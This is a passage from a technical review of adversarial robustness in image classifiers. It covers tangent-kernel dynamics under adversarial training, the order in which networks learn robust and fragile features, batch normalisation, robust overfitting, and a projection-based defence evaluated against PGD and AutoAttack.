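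Under both kinds of training, the kernel changed quickly at first and then slowed down. With adversarial training it moved further from its starting point, but after a few epochs it nearly stopped changing in shape and in size. With standard training it kept growing, and its norm ended up orders of magnitude larger. Tsilivis and Kempe consider this unsurprising, since each entry of the kernel measures the similarity between two images and a robust model's measure of similarity should be more conservative. Their set-up may also play a part, because nothing in it explicitly limited the weights' growth. They used a constant learning rate and did not use weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small.

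Adversarial training also gave the top 20 eigenvalues a larger share of the spectrum. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the kernel comes to depend more on its most robust features. Two steps in this argument are uncertain. They had tested the robustness of individual eigenfeatures only for fixed infinite-width kernels, so the top eigenfeatures of an adversarially trained kernel may not be the robust ones. They also treat an eigenvalue as the weight of its feature in the final prediction. But with a fixed kernel, an eigenvalue determines how fast training fits the feature, not its final size on the training data.

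The share of the top eigenvalues also depends on the attack used in training. When they trained on MNIST with one-step FGSM instead of PGD, it fell below its level under standard training. They connect this to catastrophic overfitting, a known failure in which a network resists one-step attacks but remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

A second study's results agree with only part of this. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs and computed its tangent kernel on 500 training images.

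| | Tsilivis and Kempe | Loo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network for CIFAR-10 | Six-layer convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
| ℓ∞ radius | 8/255 | 4/255, repeated at 8/255 |
| When the kernel settles | Much earlier with adversarial training | Within about 30 epochs with either kind of training at 4/255 |
| Spectrum with adversarial training | Larger share in the top 20 eigenvalues | Higher effective rank |

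The studies disagree about how long the adversarial kernel takes to settle. Loo and colleagues found that it takes longer at 8/255 than at 4/255, so using the same radius as Tsilivis and Kempe doesn't remove the disagreement. The networks differ, and the choice of images for the kernel may matter too. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) computes separate kernels for clean and adversarial images to make this kind of comparison.

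The two results on the spectrum can both be true, because a kernel with one very large eigenvalue and a long tail of small ones can score high on both measures. Effective rank measures how evenly the eigenvalues are spread. If pᵢ is eigenvalue i divided by the sum of all eigenvalues, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which ranges from 1 for a single nonzero eigenvalue to n for n equal ones. The example with one eigenvalue of 100 and 249 of 1 has an effective rank of 93, and its top 20 eigenvalues account for 98% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. A kernel with 25 equal nonzero eigenvalues scores lower on both measures, with an effective rank of 25 and a share of 80%. Adversarial training might produce a spectrum like the first one, but neither measure shows which features are in the tail or how robust they are.

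Loo and colleagues also trained a network normally for 50 epochs and then adversarially for another 50. The switch caused a burst of change in the kernel, but it was small compared with the one at the start of training. They infer that the kernel from standard training is closer to the adversarial kernel than to the initial one.

They then generated images that matched the top four eigenvectors of each kernel as closely as possible. The images for the initial kernel looked like noise, those for the standard kernel showed faint edges, and those for the adversarial kernel clearly resembled particular classes. These results fit Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that adversarial training purifies features, although features that people can recognise are not necessarily robust.

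### Robustness from the learned kernel alone

A robust network might owe its robustness to its features or to the way it combines them. To separate these, Loo and colleagues trained a network, froze its kernel, and discarded its output. They then fitted a new classifier

f(x) = (w − w₀) · ∇f(x; w₀)

where w₀ are the weights at the moment of freezing and the gradient is with respect to the weights. The new classifier starts at zero for every image, so it inherits only the features. If it is robust after training on clean images alone, the robustness must come from the kernel.

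They tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10 with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. In the table, "clean" and "attacked" refer to the test images, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Source of the frozen kernel | New classifier trained on clean images: clean / attacked | New classifier trained adversarially: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 34.11% / 0.00% | 10.46% / 6.27% |
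| 100 epochs of standard training | 85.06% / 41.41% | 84.85% / 76.15% |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.65% / 55.46% | 81.23% / 57.50% |

Ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.58% accuracy on clean images and 51.77% under attack. The classifier that used the adversarial kernel therefore had all of this robustness, although it was trained without adversarial images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 24.42% to 27.35%.

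More surprisingly, a new classifier on the frozen standard kernel reached 41.41% accuracy under this attack without any adversarial training. The normally trained ResNet-18 that the kernel comes from has essentially no accuracy under the same attack. The classifier's three runs varied widely, with a reported spread of 9.75 points. At the larger radius of 8/255, its accuracy was 32.29%.

These numbers may overstate robustness. Loo and colleagues point out that PGD was designed to fool ordinary networks and that its strength against frozen-kernel classifiers is unproven. The 76.15% figure is more than 24 points above ordinary adversarial training with similar clean accuracy, and a gain that large needs confirmation from other kinds of attack. Loo and colleagues also report that adversarial examples made against frozen-kernel classifiers are far less effective on ordinary networks. They take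 this as a sign that the two use different features, but it could also mean that PGD finds poor perturbations when it attacks frozen-kernel classifiers.

Small changes to the kernel also had surprisingly large effects. Starting from a network with 10 epochs of adversarial training, the frozen-kernel classifier reached 62.09% accuracy under attack. Loo and colleagues repeated the second stage with ordinary gradient descent at a very low learning rate, which let the kernel change. The kernel distance was only 0.014, but accuracy under attack fell to 44.99%. In another version, they kept the linear classifier but let the network's normalisation statistics change. The kernel distance was only 0.0012, but accuracy fell to 30.80% on clean images and 19.45% under attack. A nearly constant kernel distance is therefore poor evidence that a network's robustness has stopped changing.

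### Early kernels and fragile predictions

If the final standard kernel can support a fairly robust classifier, something else must make the normally trained network fragile. Loo and colleagues point to the kernels it had earlier in training. A network's output is the sum of the changes training has made to it, and each change depends on the kernel at that moment. By about epoch 30, the network had essentially fitted the training data, so the more robust kernel that followed had little effect on its output.

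Two measurements support this account. Classifiers fitted on frozen kernels from standard training were more robust when the kernel came from later in training, and kernels from early in training gave little robustness. Loo and colleagues also took adversarial examples from networks at different stages of standard training and tested them on the fully trained network. The examples' effectiveness rose sharply over the first 15 epochs and then slowly declined, which suggests that the fully trained network fails more like some of its earlier versions than like a classifier built on its final kernel.

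This result can be consistent with the finding that robust features come first, because the two studies compared different things. Tsilivis and Kempe compared eigenfeatures within one fixed kernel and found that those learned first are more robust. Loo and colleagues compared whole classifiers built on kernels from different epochs and found that the later kernels were more robust. An early kernel's top eigenfeatures could be robust even if its classifier is fragile, because a fully fitted classifier also uses the fragile eigenfeatures. Testing this would require attacking the individual eigenfeatures of learned kernels, as Tsilivis and Kempe did for fixed ones.

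Adversarial examples computed from ResNet-18's initial kernel did not transfer to the trained network at all, whereas those computed from the initial kernel of Tsilivis and Kempe's wide two-layer networks worked as well as direct attacks. The difference may arise partly because the classifier built on ResNet-18's initial kernel was right on only 34% of clean images, so its errors had little in common with those of an accurate network.

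## Robustness tracked over the course of training

Researchers have also followed ordinary finite networks through training without freezing their kernels. They generally find that networks learn simple, high-variance patterns first. Whether robustness also peaks early depends on which kind of robustness they tested. Few measured the variance of the learned features.

### Low frequencies and large principal components first

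In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves, which ranged from 5 to 50 cycles on the interval from 0 to 1. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. This agrees with the kernel formulas, in which a component's size in the labels does not affect its learning speed.

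They also describe low frequencies as more robust, meaning less affected by random changes in the trained network's weights rather than in its inputs. Slow waves are also less sensitive to changes in the input, as the example of waves on a circle showed.

Rahaman and colleagues added a wave-shaped error to the labels of two MNIST digit classes. When the error had a high frequency, the loss on correct labels fell early in training, when the network had fitted the digits but not yet the error, and then rose. Low-frequency errors did more harm because the network fitted them easily. Stopping early therefore protects against label noise only if the network learns the noise more slowly than the signal.

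*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the same preference for low frequencies in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes that improved CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to raise the learned function's frequency overall but lower it near the examples of each class. A single frequency measurement for the whole function can therefore misrepresent its behaviour close to the data, where small perturbations act.

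The first direct link to variance came from Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*. They studied linear networks with L wide layers and proved that, early in training, the gap between a weight and its final value shrinks at each step by a factor of about

1 − ηLλⱼ

where λⱼ is proportional to the variance of the inputs along principal component j. Depth speeds up every direction equally, so the order is the same as for one layer. Saxe and colleagues found that alignment also matters, but their networks start with weights close to zero. The starting weights here are large enough to keep the tangent kernel nearly fixed.

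Five-layer linear networks trained on CIFAR-10's cats and dogs followed the predicted order throughout training, and whitening the images removed that order. Hacohen and Weinshall also noticed that the best weights were often larger along low-variance components. Linear theory associates these late, large weights with fragility, but Hacohen and Weinshall did not test this by attacking the networks.

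To study nonlinear networks, they trained 100 convolutional networks on five classes of small mammals from CIFAR-100. During training, they tested the networks on images reduced to their leading principal components. With only 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few epochs and then fell. With 100 or 1,000 components, it kept rising, and it rose for longer with 1,000. The networks evidently relied most on the leading components early in training.

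The researchers also recorded how soon networks learned each picture of a cat or dog, and how many leading principal components a linear classifier needed to classify it correctly. The correlation was −0.93, so networks strongly tended to learn the pictures that needed fewer components first. Variance explains only part of this order, because separately trained networks still learned images in a similar order after whitening, which equalizes the variance of the components, though they agreed less.

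### Kernel-like and ordinary training compared

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, tested how much learning order changes when a network can learn its own features. They replaced the network's output f with

f₀ + α(f − f₀)

where f₀ is the output at the starting weights, and divided the learning rate by α². Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training. With α = 100, small changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, and they confirmed that the tangent kernel barely moved. Ordinary training is faster, so they compared the two at equal training loss.

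A ResNet-18 learned easy CIFAR-10 images before difficult ones under both ordinary and kernel-like training, and the difference was larger under ordinary training. When 15% of the images had wrong labels, both networks learned the correctly labelled images first. This phase lasted until the loss on those images had fallen to 1.25 in ordinary training and 1.5 in kernel-like training. The ordinary network also reached a lower test loss, so it was more robust to label noise.

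For changed data, the early result was the opposite. One task was to recognise blond people in celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men were blond. Another was to tell water birds from land birds in photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird. Early in training, the kernel-like networks did better on images where the misleading cue did not apply. Later the gap closed, and the ordinary networks ended slightly ahead on the birds. Ordinary training seems to favour patterns that most examples share, which helps when the exceptions are wrongly labelled but hurts when they are correctly labelled, as with water birds photographed on land.

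George and colleagues explain the difference with a linear predictor whose weight along each principal component is half the square of a trainable parameter. If all parameters start equal, kernel-like training learns each direction at a speed proportional to its variance. Ordinary training from small starting weights learns each direction at a speed roughly proportional to λ|a|, as in the two-layer linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

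The two orders can therefore be exact opposites. Unlike real networks, the model assigns each parameter to one principal component in advance, so it proves that a reversal is possible but not that it is common.

### Robust features before fragile ones

The most direct evidence on whether networks learn robust or fragile features first comes from Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. They built a version of CIFAR-10 in which the two kinds of feature indicated different classes, by taking "robustified" images of one class, made with the method of Ilyas and colleagues, and adding fragile features of the neighbouring class. They could then tell which kind of feature a network relied on from its predictions on ordinary test images.

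Accuracy based on the robust features rose to about 80% in the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Accuracy based on the fragile features rose slowly and eventually overtook it.

Benz and colleagues conclude that the network forgets most of the robust features it learned first, but the fall in accuracy based on those features does not by itself establish this. On an ordinary test image, the robust and fragile features now lead to different labels, so this accuracy drops as soon as the fragile features outweigh the robust ones, even if the network still uses both. The evidence that the network learns robust features first is stronger. This order fits the variance account, since the added perturbations are small compared with the visible content of the images, but the two kinds of feature probably also differ in smoothness.

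Their second measurement is less convincing. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to an image and with respect to a slightly noisy copy, then took the cosine similarity of the two gradients. This similarity fell over the course of standard training but stayed close to 1 in adversarial training. They interpret the fall as a shift towards fragile features.

But the measure tracks how close to linear the network is around an image, which is not the same as robustness. A two-class linear classifier always scores 1, however easy it is to attack. The two are related, since training a network to keep the measure high improved accuracy under attack by a large margin, but a decline in the measure doesn't show which features the network has learned.

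Benz and colleagues also computed attacks from a ResNet-18 at different training epochs and tried them on five other networks. The attacks' success rate rose sharply over the early epochs and then declined gradually. Loo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked a trained network using its own earlier versions.

### The role of batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each hidden activation using its mean and variance over the current batch of training examples. It usually speeds up training and improves accuracy. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) had already argued that it makes networks less robust, and Benz and colleagues found the same on three datasets. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 92.15% to 95.6%, but lowered accuracy under PGD attack at ℓ2 radius 0.25 from 29.24% to 9.15%.

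Batch normalisation also affected the order of learning. Without it, networks trained on the conflicting images relied on the robust features rather than the fragile ones throughout training. On the randomly relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues, where most of the useful information is fragile, a network without batch normalisation never did better than chance, while a network with it started to learn after about 25 epochs.

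The linear theory suggests that rescaling activations to similar variances removes some of the advantage of high-variance features, so the network should learn low-variance features sooner. The experiments did not test this explanation. Alternatively, networks without normalisation may simply be harder to train and might eventually have learned the fragile features.

In tests with natural corruptions, networks without normalisation were more robust to noise than networks with it, but less robust to fog and reduced contrast.

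In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) asked whether fragile features are useful for building a robust network. They adversarially trained only the batch normalisation layers of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, which made it moderately robust. The same procedure on a network with random weights gave no meaningful robustness. This result, like that of Loo and colleagues with frozen-kernel classifiers, suggests that a fragile network can contain features that support a more robust one.

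### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images rises, peaks and then falls, while the loss on attacked training images keeps decreasing. The paper calls this robust overfitting. In its main CIFAR-10 experiment, the learning rate was first reduced at epoch 100, and the peak came shortly afterwards.

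The table gives test accuracy under attack at the best epoch and at the end of training. The attack radii are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2, except on ImageNet, where they are 4/255 and 76/255. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack: best / final | ℓ2 attack: best / final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% / 54.4% | 74.8% / 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% / 48.6% | 71.6% / 68.9% |
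| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% / 21.4% | 43.2% / 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% / 14.5% | 37.0% / 5.2% |

Picking the best epoch on the test images makes the peak look slightly higher than it is, but most of these gaps are too large for that to matter. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove the effect. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and data augmentation, but none of these methods alone did much better than stopping early.

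Robust overfitting resembles the pattern that Benz and colleagues describe, in which a network first learns robust features and then fragile ones, but is probably a different phenomenon. In standard training, fragile features improve accuracy on clean test images, so training favours them. Adversarial training penalises such features at every step. Robust overfitting occurs when robustness on the training images stops carrying over to new images.

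Robust overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports that it is absent when the training perturbations are small and dominant when they are large. Standard training is the limiting case in which the perturbations have size zero, so robust overfitting disappears as training approaches the setting where Benz and colleagues saw fragile features take over.

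*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of labels that assign each image to one class with full certainty. This memorisation could still be connected to variance, because the low-variance weights that a linear model learns last also contain the most sampling noise. But these studies did not measure whether the memorised patterns lie in low-variance directions.

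### Corruption robustness in the first layers

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 normally and compared its internal features for clean images with those for copies altered by natural corruptions. Their main measure was centred kernel alignment, which assesses whether images with similar features when clean still have similar features when corrupted.

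In the first layers, this similarity declined during training, more steeply for severe corruptions. In deeper layers, it fluctuated without a clear decline. The estimated information shared by clean and corrupted features also fell in the early layers but stayed flat in the last stage.

Stable features are not necessarily useful ones. A layer that computed only an image's average brightness would hardly react to blur, but it would be of little help in recognising objects. Yang and colleagues therefore intervened on the weights, in two ways:

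- Early-Phase Stabilization (EPS) freezes the shallow layers at a chosen epoch while the deeper layers continue to train.
- Asymmetric Weight Reversion (AWR) trains the whole network for a while, then resets the shallow layers to weights saved earlier. These layers then continue at a much lower learning rate.

ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet photographs with added corruptions. A ResNet-50's accuracy on it rose from 39.2% with normal training to 42.5% with EPS and 43.1% with AWR. AWR reached 46.5% when combined with an improved training recipe, but the recipe accounts for part of that gain.

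The paper reports clean accuracy for ImageNet networks that combined EPS or AWR with five common training techniques, but not for these headline results. The corruption error in the table is an average over four sets of corrupted images, and lower is better.

| Technique | Clean accuracy: alone / with EPS / with AWR | Corruption error: alone / with EPS / with AWR |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 76.1% / 76.2% / 74.1% | 73.4 / 72.9 / 72.4 |
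| AutoAugment | 76.4% / 74.3% / 74.3% | 74.9 / 74.1 / 73.0 |
| CutMix | 76.9% / 74.3% / 74.4% | 77.1 / 75.7 / 76.0 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6% / 74.5% / 74.7% | 76.5 / 75.4 / 75.2 |
| Dropout | 76.3% / 73.9% / 74.0% | 77.6 / 75.7 / 76.6 |

In nine of the ten cases, clean accuracy fell by about 2 to 2.6 points, so the headline runs probably lost a similar amount. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of the dataset, clean accuracy changed less, by between −1.0 and +0.9 points across five architectures, while corruption error fell by 0.6 to 11.5 points. Gains in real bad weather were small. Two networks labelled the parts of street scenes photographed in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and their average scores rose by 0.1 and 0.7 points.

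The choice of freezing epoch may have inflated the results. Yang and colleagues aimed to freeze when clean and corrupted features were most similar, but they also tested freezing epochs from 0 to 40 on corrupted test images. Tuning on test images can exaggerate a gain, but EPS beat normal training at every epoch they tried, so tuning cannot explain the whole effect.

Freezing the shallow layers at epoch 0, which leaves them at their random starting weights, made the network more robust than normal training did. Freezing them later made the benefit slightly smaller. The gain therefore can't depend on the shallow layers having first learned robust features. A simpler explanation is that normal training teaches these layers to respond to fine detail that corruption destroys, and freezing them prevents this. It would also explain why the modified networks made fewer errors when the researchers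 disturbed the middle and high frequencies of the images.

### Label noise in modular arithmetic

In an appendix to his master's thesis, *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) found that shallow features kept improving instead of fading. He trained small networks with two hidden layers to add or multiply two numbers modulo a fixed number. Training lasted 850 epochs, and 32% of the training examples had noisy labels.

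At intervals, he fitted a separate predictor, a kernel method using the Laplace kernel, to the first layer's activations. The full network's test accuracy eventually declined as the network overfitted the wrong labels. The kernel predictor's accuracy kept rising, and in networks with ReLU units it was sometimes about 30 points higher than the full network's. Predictors fitted to the second layer were less accurate, but they did not get worse over time either.

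Part of the advantage may come from the kernel method itself, but Pasternak used the same method throughout training, so the improvement over time must come from the features. He suggests that the overfitting happens in the network's final linear layer. The thesis covers only fully connected networks on mathematical tasks, and he notes that the results may not extend to images, language or transformers. The experiment concerns only label noise, so it does not contradict the decline Yang and colleagues saw under image corruption.

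### Which studies measured variance

Among the studies that followed networks through training, only Hacohen and Weinshall's directly measured variance along individual directions. It did so in the raw images and did not test adversarial or corruption robustness. Benz and colleagues, Rice and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues tested robustness but did not measure the variance of individual features. Their results would look much the same if networks learned smooth functions first for reasons unrelated to variance.

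In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) measured both variance and robustness, but only after training. They computed the feature covariance in each hidden layer of fully connected networks trained on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. They trained some networks in the usual way and others one layer at a time, with a penalty that controls the distances between and within classes.

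The usual networks were less robust to FGSM. Their variances also fell off more slowly beyond the largest eigenvalues, which left relatively more variance in the minor directions. Ren and colleagues argue that this slow decline explains the fragility. But they did not attack individual directions, and the two training methods differ in many ways, so the slow decline could be a side effect of whatever makes these networks fragile.

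## Keeping only the robust features of a trained network

If a network is fragile because it uses some fragile directions, deleting those directions after training should make it more robust. Singh and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with their method, Robust Feature Inference (RFI). RFI slightly improved the robustness of some networks that had already been adversarially trained, but ordinary networks still had almost no robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe ran a related test on tangent kernels.

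Even in linear models, deleting fragile features can increase the adversarial error. In the earlier worked example with Δ = 0.5, deleting the fragile variance-0.25 direction slightly raised the robust score. But by Scetbon and Dohmatob's formula, the same deletion raises the adversarial error from 0.50 to 0.90, because the lost accuracy adds more error than the attack did. Deletion lowers this error only when Δ exceeds about 1.04.

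### How the projection works

RFI changes only the output layer of a trained network, in five steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the last hidden layer's activations, φ(x). A ResNet-18 has 512 of them per image.
2. Compute the matrix Σ, the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, and find its eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ.
3. For each class c, with output weights β_c, give every eigenvector the robustness score λᵢ(β_cᵀuᵢ)².
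4. Keep the K highest-scoring eigenvectors for each class, and pool them across classes into one set, the columns of a matrix U.
5. Replace the output weights β with UUᵀβ, which removes their components along all other eigenvectors.

The new weights have the same shape as the old ones, so the network runs as fast as before. On a ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues measured 0.370 milliseconds per image with the projection and 0.369 without it.

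The original output layer already uses only a small part of the activation space, because its ten weight vectors span at most ten of the 512 dimensions. The projection tilts these vectors towards the high-scoring eigenvectors.

Singh and colleagues set K to the number of classes because the eigenvalues fell sharply after the tenth on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They also cite neural collapse, the tendency of each class's activations to converge on a single point late in training, since ten such points span at most ten dimensions. The pooled set can be larger than K because different classes may select different eigenvectors. With K = 10 on CIFAR-10, it contains between 10 and 100 eigenvectors.

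### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 with K = 10, before and after the projection. The attacks are PGD attacks on the network being tested. IAT, C&W and TRADES are variants of adversarial training.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% | 0.39% → 9.73% |
| Standard, on "robustified" images | 78.69% → 78.75% | 1.30% → 7.01% | 9.63% → 11.00% |
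| Adversarial, PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% | 54.61% → 55.03% |
| Adversarial, IAT | 91.86% → 91.26% | 44.76% → 46.95% | 62.53% → 64.31% |
| Adversarial, C&W | 85.16% → 84.91% | 40.12% → 42.33% | 55.18% → 56.68% |
| Adversarial, TRADES | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% | 59.87% → 61.27% |

A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack. After the projection, the standard network still scores below that under both attacks. It also loses almost 7 points of clean accuracy, so the deleted directions carried a good deal of information about ordinary test images.

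The adversarially trained networks lost at most 0.6 points of clean accuracy and gained between 0.4 and 2.2 points under attack. The PGD-trained network gained about one point or less at every radius tested (2/255 to 16/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.25 to 1 for ℓ2).

The gains were smaller on harder datasets. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 improved from 20.08% to 20.91% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a ResNet-50 improved from 33.38% to 33.50%, or 12 more correct answers on 10,000 images.

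### Adaptive and transfer attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and computes perturbations against the defended network. The attacks in the table above are adaptive. In a transfer attack, the perturbations come from another network, such as the undefended network.

Adaptive attacks are usually stronger, so they give a more realistic estimate of robustness. But some defences only distort the gradients that PGD follows, so PGD fails even though successful perturbations exist. Transfer attacks help detect this problem. If perturbations computed on the undefended network do more damage than adaptive ones, the adaptive attack was too weak.

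Singh and colleagues ran both kinds of attack. They also repeated the experiment on calibrated networks, using temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one constant so that the network's confidence better matches its accuracy. These are the results for the PGD-trained ResNet-18 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255:

| Version | Perturbations computed on | Original network's accuracy | Projected network's accuracy |
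|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | Original network | 42.20% | 46.02% |
| Uncalibrated | Projected network | 34.80% | 43.29% |
| Calibrated | Original network | 42.96% | 41.38% |
| Calibrated | Projected network | 42.85% | 50.08% |

Without calibration, the projected network passes the check because its accuracy is lower under the adaptive attack (43.29%) than under the transfer attack (46.02%). The original network fails because perturbations made for the projected network reduce the original's accuracy to 34.80%, compared with 42.20% under its own attack. For the C&W-trained network, the corresponding accuracies are 3.92% and about 40%.

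Singh and colleagues conclude that the projected network generates stronger attacks. But the result also means that PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of some original networks. It may have overestimated that of the projected networks too, so a difference of one or two points is hard to interpret.

With calibration, the projected network fails the check. Singh and colleagues report that the projection improves calibrated CIFAR-10 networks by 4 to 9 points under adaptive attack, but perturbations from the original network cut the projected network's accuracy from 50.08% to 41.38%. The same thing happened with all four kinds of adversarial training. Dividing every class score by the same positive constant cannot change which class scores highest, so it cannot make a network more robust. It does change the loss whose gradient PGD follows, and can therefore weaken the attack. (Clean accuracy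 also differs by up to 1.6 points between the calibrated and uncalibrated networks, so they may differ in more than scaling.)

Another of their experiments suggests that attack error can be as large as the reported gains. They computed Σ from a single test image instead of the training set. By their formula, the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue then points along that image's activations. Projecting the activations onto this direction leaves them unchanged, so the predictions should stay the same. The PGD-trained network's clean accuracy barely changed, from 83.53% to 83.52%, but its measured accuracy under ℓ∞ attack rose from 42.20% to 44.08%, a larger gain than the projection based on the training set achieved.

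### Results under AutoAttack

AutoAttack, a stronger test, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square, a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks.

Singh and colleagues applied the projection to eight networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark of adversarially trained models. The networks came from the research groups of Carmon, Engstrom, Rice, Wang, Pang and Addepalli. The table gives accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 before and after the projection, with K equal to the number of classes. The four attacks were run separately, and the last column gives the lowest resulting accuracy.

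| Network | AutoAttack | Most damaging single attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon | 59.53% → 60.72% | 60.18% → 60.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom | 49.25% → 50.75% | 49.90% → 51.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Rice | 53.42% → 54.64% | 50.12% → 51.19% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang | 67.31% → 67.29% | 67.41% → 67.82% |
| CIFAR-100, Pang | 31.08% → 31.29% | 31.32% → 31.88% |
| CIFAR-100, Addepalli | 27.67% → 27.80% | 28.00% → 28.10% |
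| CIFAR-100, Rice | 18.95% → 19.23% | 19.29% → 18.13% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang | 38.83% → 39.10% | 39.19% → 39.68% |

For the Carmon network and both Rice networks, AutoAttack accuracy is higher than the figure in the last column. This should be impossible, because a network that withstands all four attacks on an image also withstands each one. It happens perhaps because the separate attacks used different settings.

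If the single-attack figures are correct, the Carmon network gained at most 0.68 points instead of the reported 1.19, and the projection made Rice's CIFAR-100 network less robust. Of the five networks with consistent figures, Engstrom's gained 1.5 points and the other four gained less than 0.3 points or nothing.

Singh and colleagues argue that even small gains matter for models that are already highly optimised, and the projection adds almost no computation. They also tested two defences that adapt to each input at test time. Anti-adv took about eight times as long per image and SODEF about twice as long, and both almost always lowered accuracy under AutoAttack.

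### Changing where and how to project

When Singh and colleagues projected an earlier layer, the last convolutional layer of the PGD-trained network, from 512 channels to 10, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell from 42.20% to 36.06%. The theory does not cover this case, because the score assumes that the class outputs are weighted sums of the features, and the features of an earlier layer are processed further before they reach the outputs. They do not report clean accuracy for this test, so the network may simply have become worse at recognising images, whether attacked or not.

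Projection raised the accuracy under attack of an adversarially trained network with 512 units in its last hidden layer from 42.73% to 43.53%. Narrowing that layer did not have the same effect, as a network trained adversarially with only ten units there reached 42.43%.

These experiments do not compare the score λa² with ranking by variance alone or choosing directions at random, so they cannot show whether the small gains depend on variance, signal alignment or both. The directions RFI keeps are not necessarily the hardest to attack, because λa² measures usefulness on clean data.

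### Rebuilding a kernel from its robust eigenfeatures

Tsilivis and Kempe instead selected features by measured robustness. On the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks, with 10,000 training images each, they ranked the eigenfeatures by their accuracy under separate FGSM attacks. They then built classifiers from the r most robust eigenfeatures, for increasing r. Each classifier outputs the sum of the selected eigenfeatures, with their original eigenvalues.

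They tested these classifiers on clean images and on images perturbed with FGSM and ten-step PGD. They computed some perturbations from the reduced classifier itself (adaptive attacks) and others from the full kernel (transfer attacks).

For cars and aeroplanes, keeping only the most robust eigenfeatures gave some robustness, and this peaked at an intermediate number of features. For the ten digits, Tsilivis and Kempe found no selection of features that was both reasonably accurate and robust. They plot the accuracies but don't list them. They conclude that the robust features of a standard model are probably not enough for robust classification, and that some form of data augmentation, such as adversarial training, seems necessary.

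One possible reason is that a classifier can be fragile even if each feature it combines is robust. Suppose the correct output for an image is positive, one feature contributes +1, and another contributes −0.8, which has the wrong sign. An attacker who can change each contribution by at most 0.3 can't flip the sign of either. But the contributions sum to only 0.2, and an attacker who can change both at once can lower the sum to −0.4, making the output wrong. A classifier has to combine several eigenfeatures to tell ten digits apart, since each can predict only two digits.

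The ranking may also select poor features. On MNIST, an eigenfeature that always predicts the same digit keeps about 10% accuracy under any attack, so it ranks above an informative eigenfeature whose accuracy an attacker can reduce to zero.

### Why standard networks gain so little

After the projection, the input can affect a network's output only through the directions that RFI kept. PGD still made the projected standard network misclassify more than 95% of images at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, so small input changes must be able to move its activations far along the high-scoring directions. The robustness score cannot detect this because it does not account for how strongly the hidden layers amplify a perturbation.

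Adversarial training changes the hidden layers so that small input changes affect the activations less. The projection can then remove some of the remaining weakness, but there is less to remove. This explanation fits both the small gains of the adversarially trained networks and the failure of the standard kernels on MNIST.

The frozen-kernel experiments of Loo and colleagues suggest that a standard network may still contain the features needed for a more robust classifier. Their classifier relearned how to combine the gradients of all the network's weights, whereas RFI only deletes components from the existing output weights.

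### Related defences for language and vision-language models

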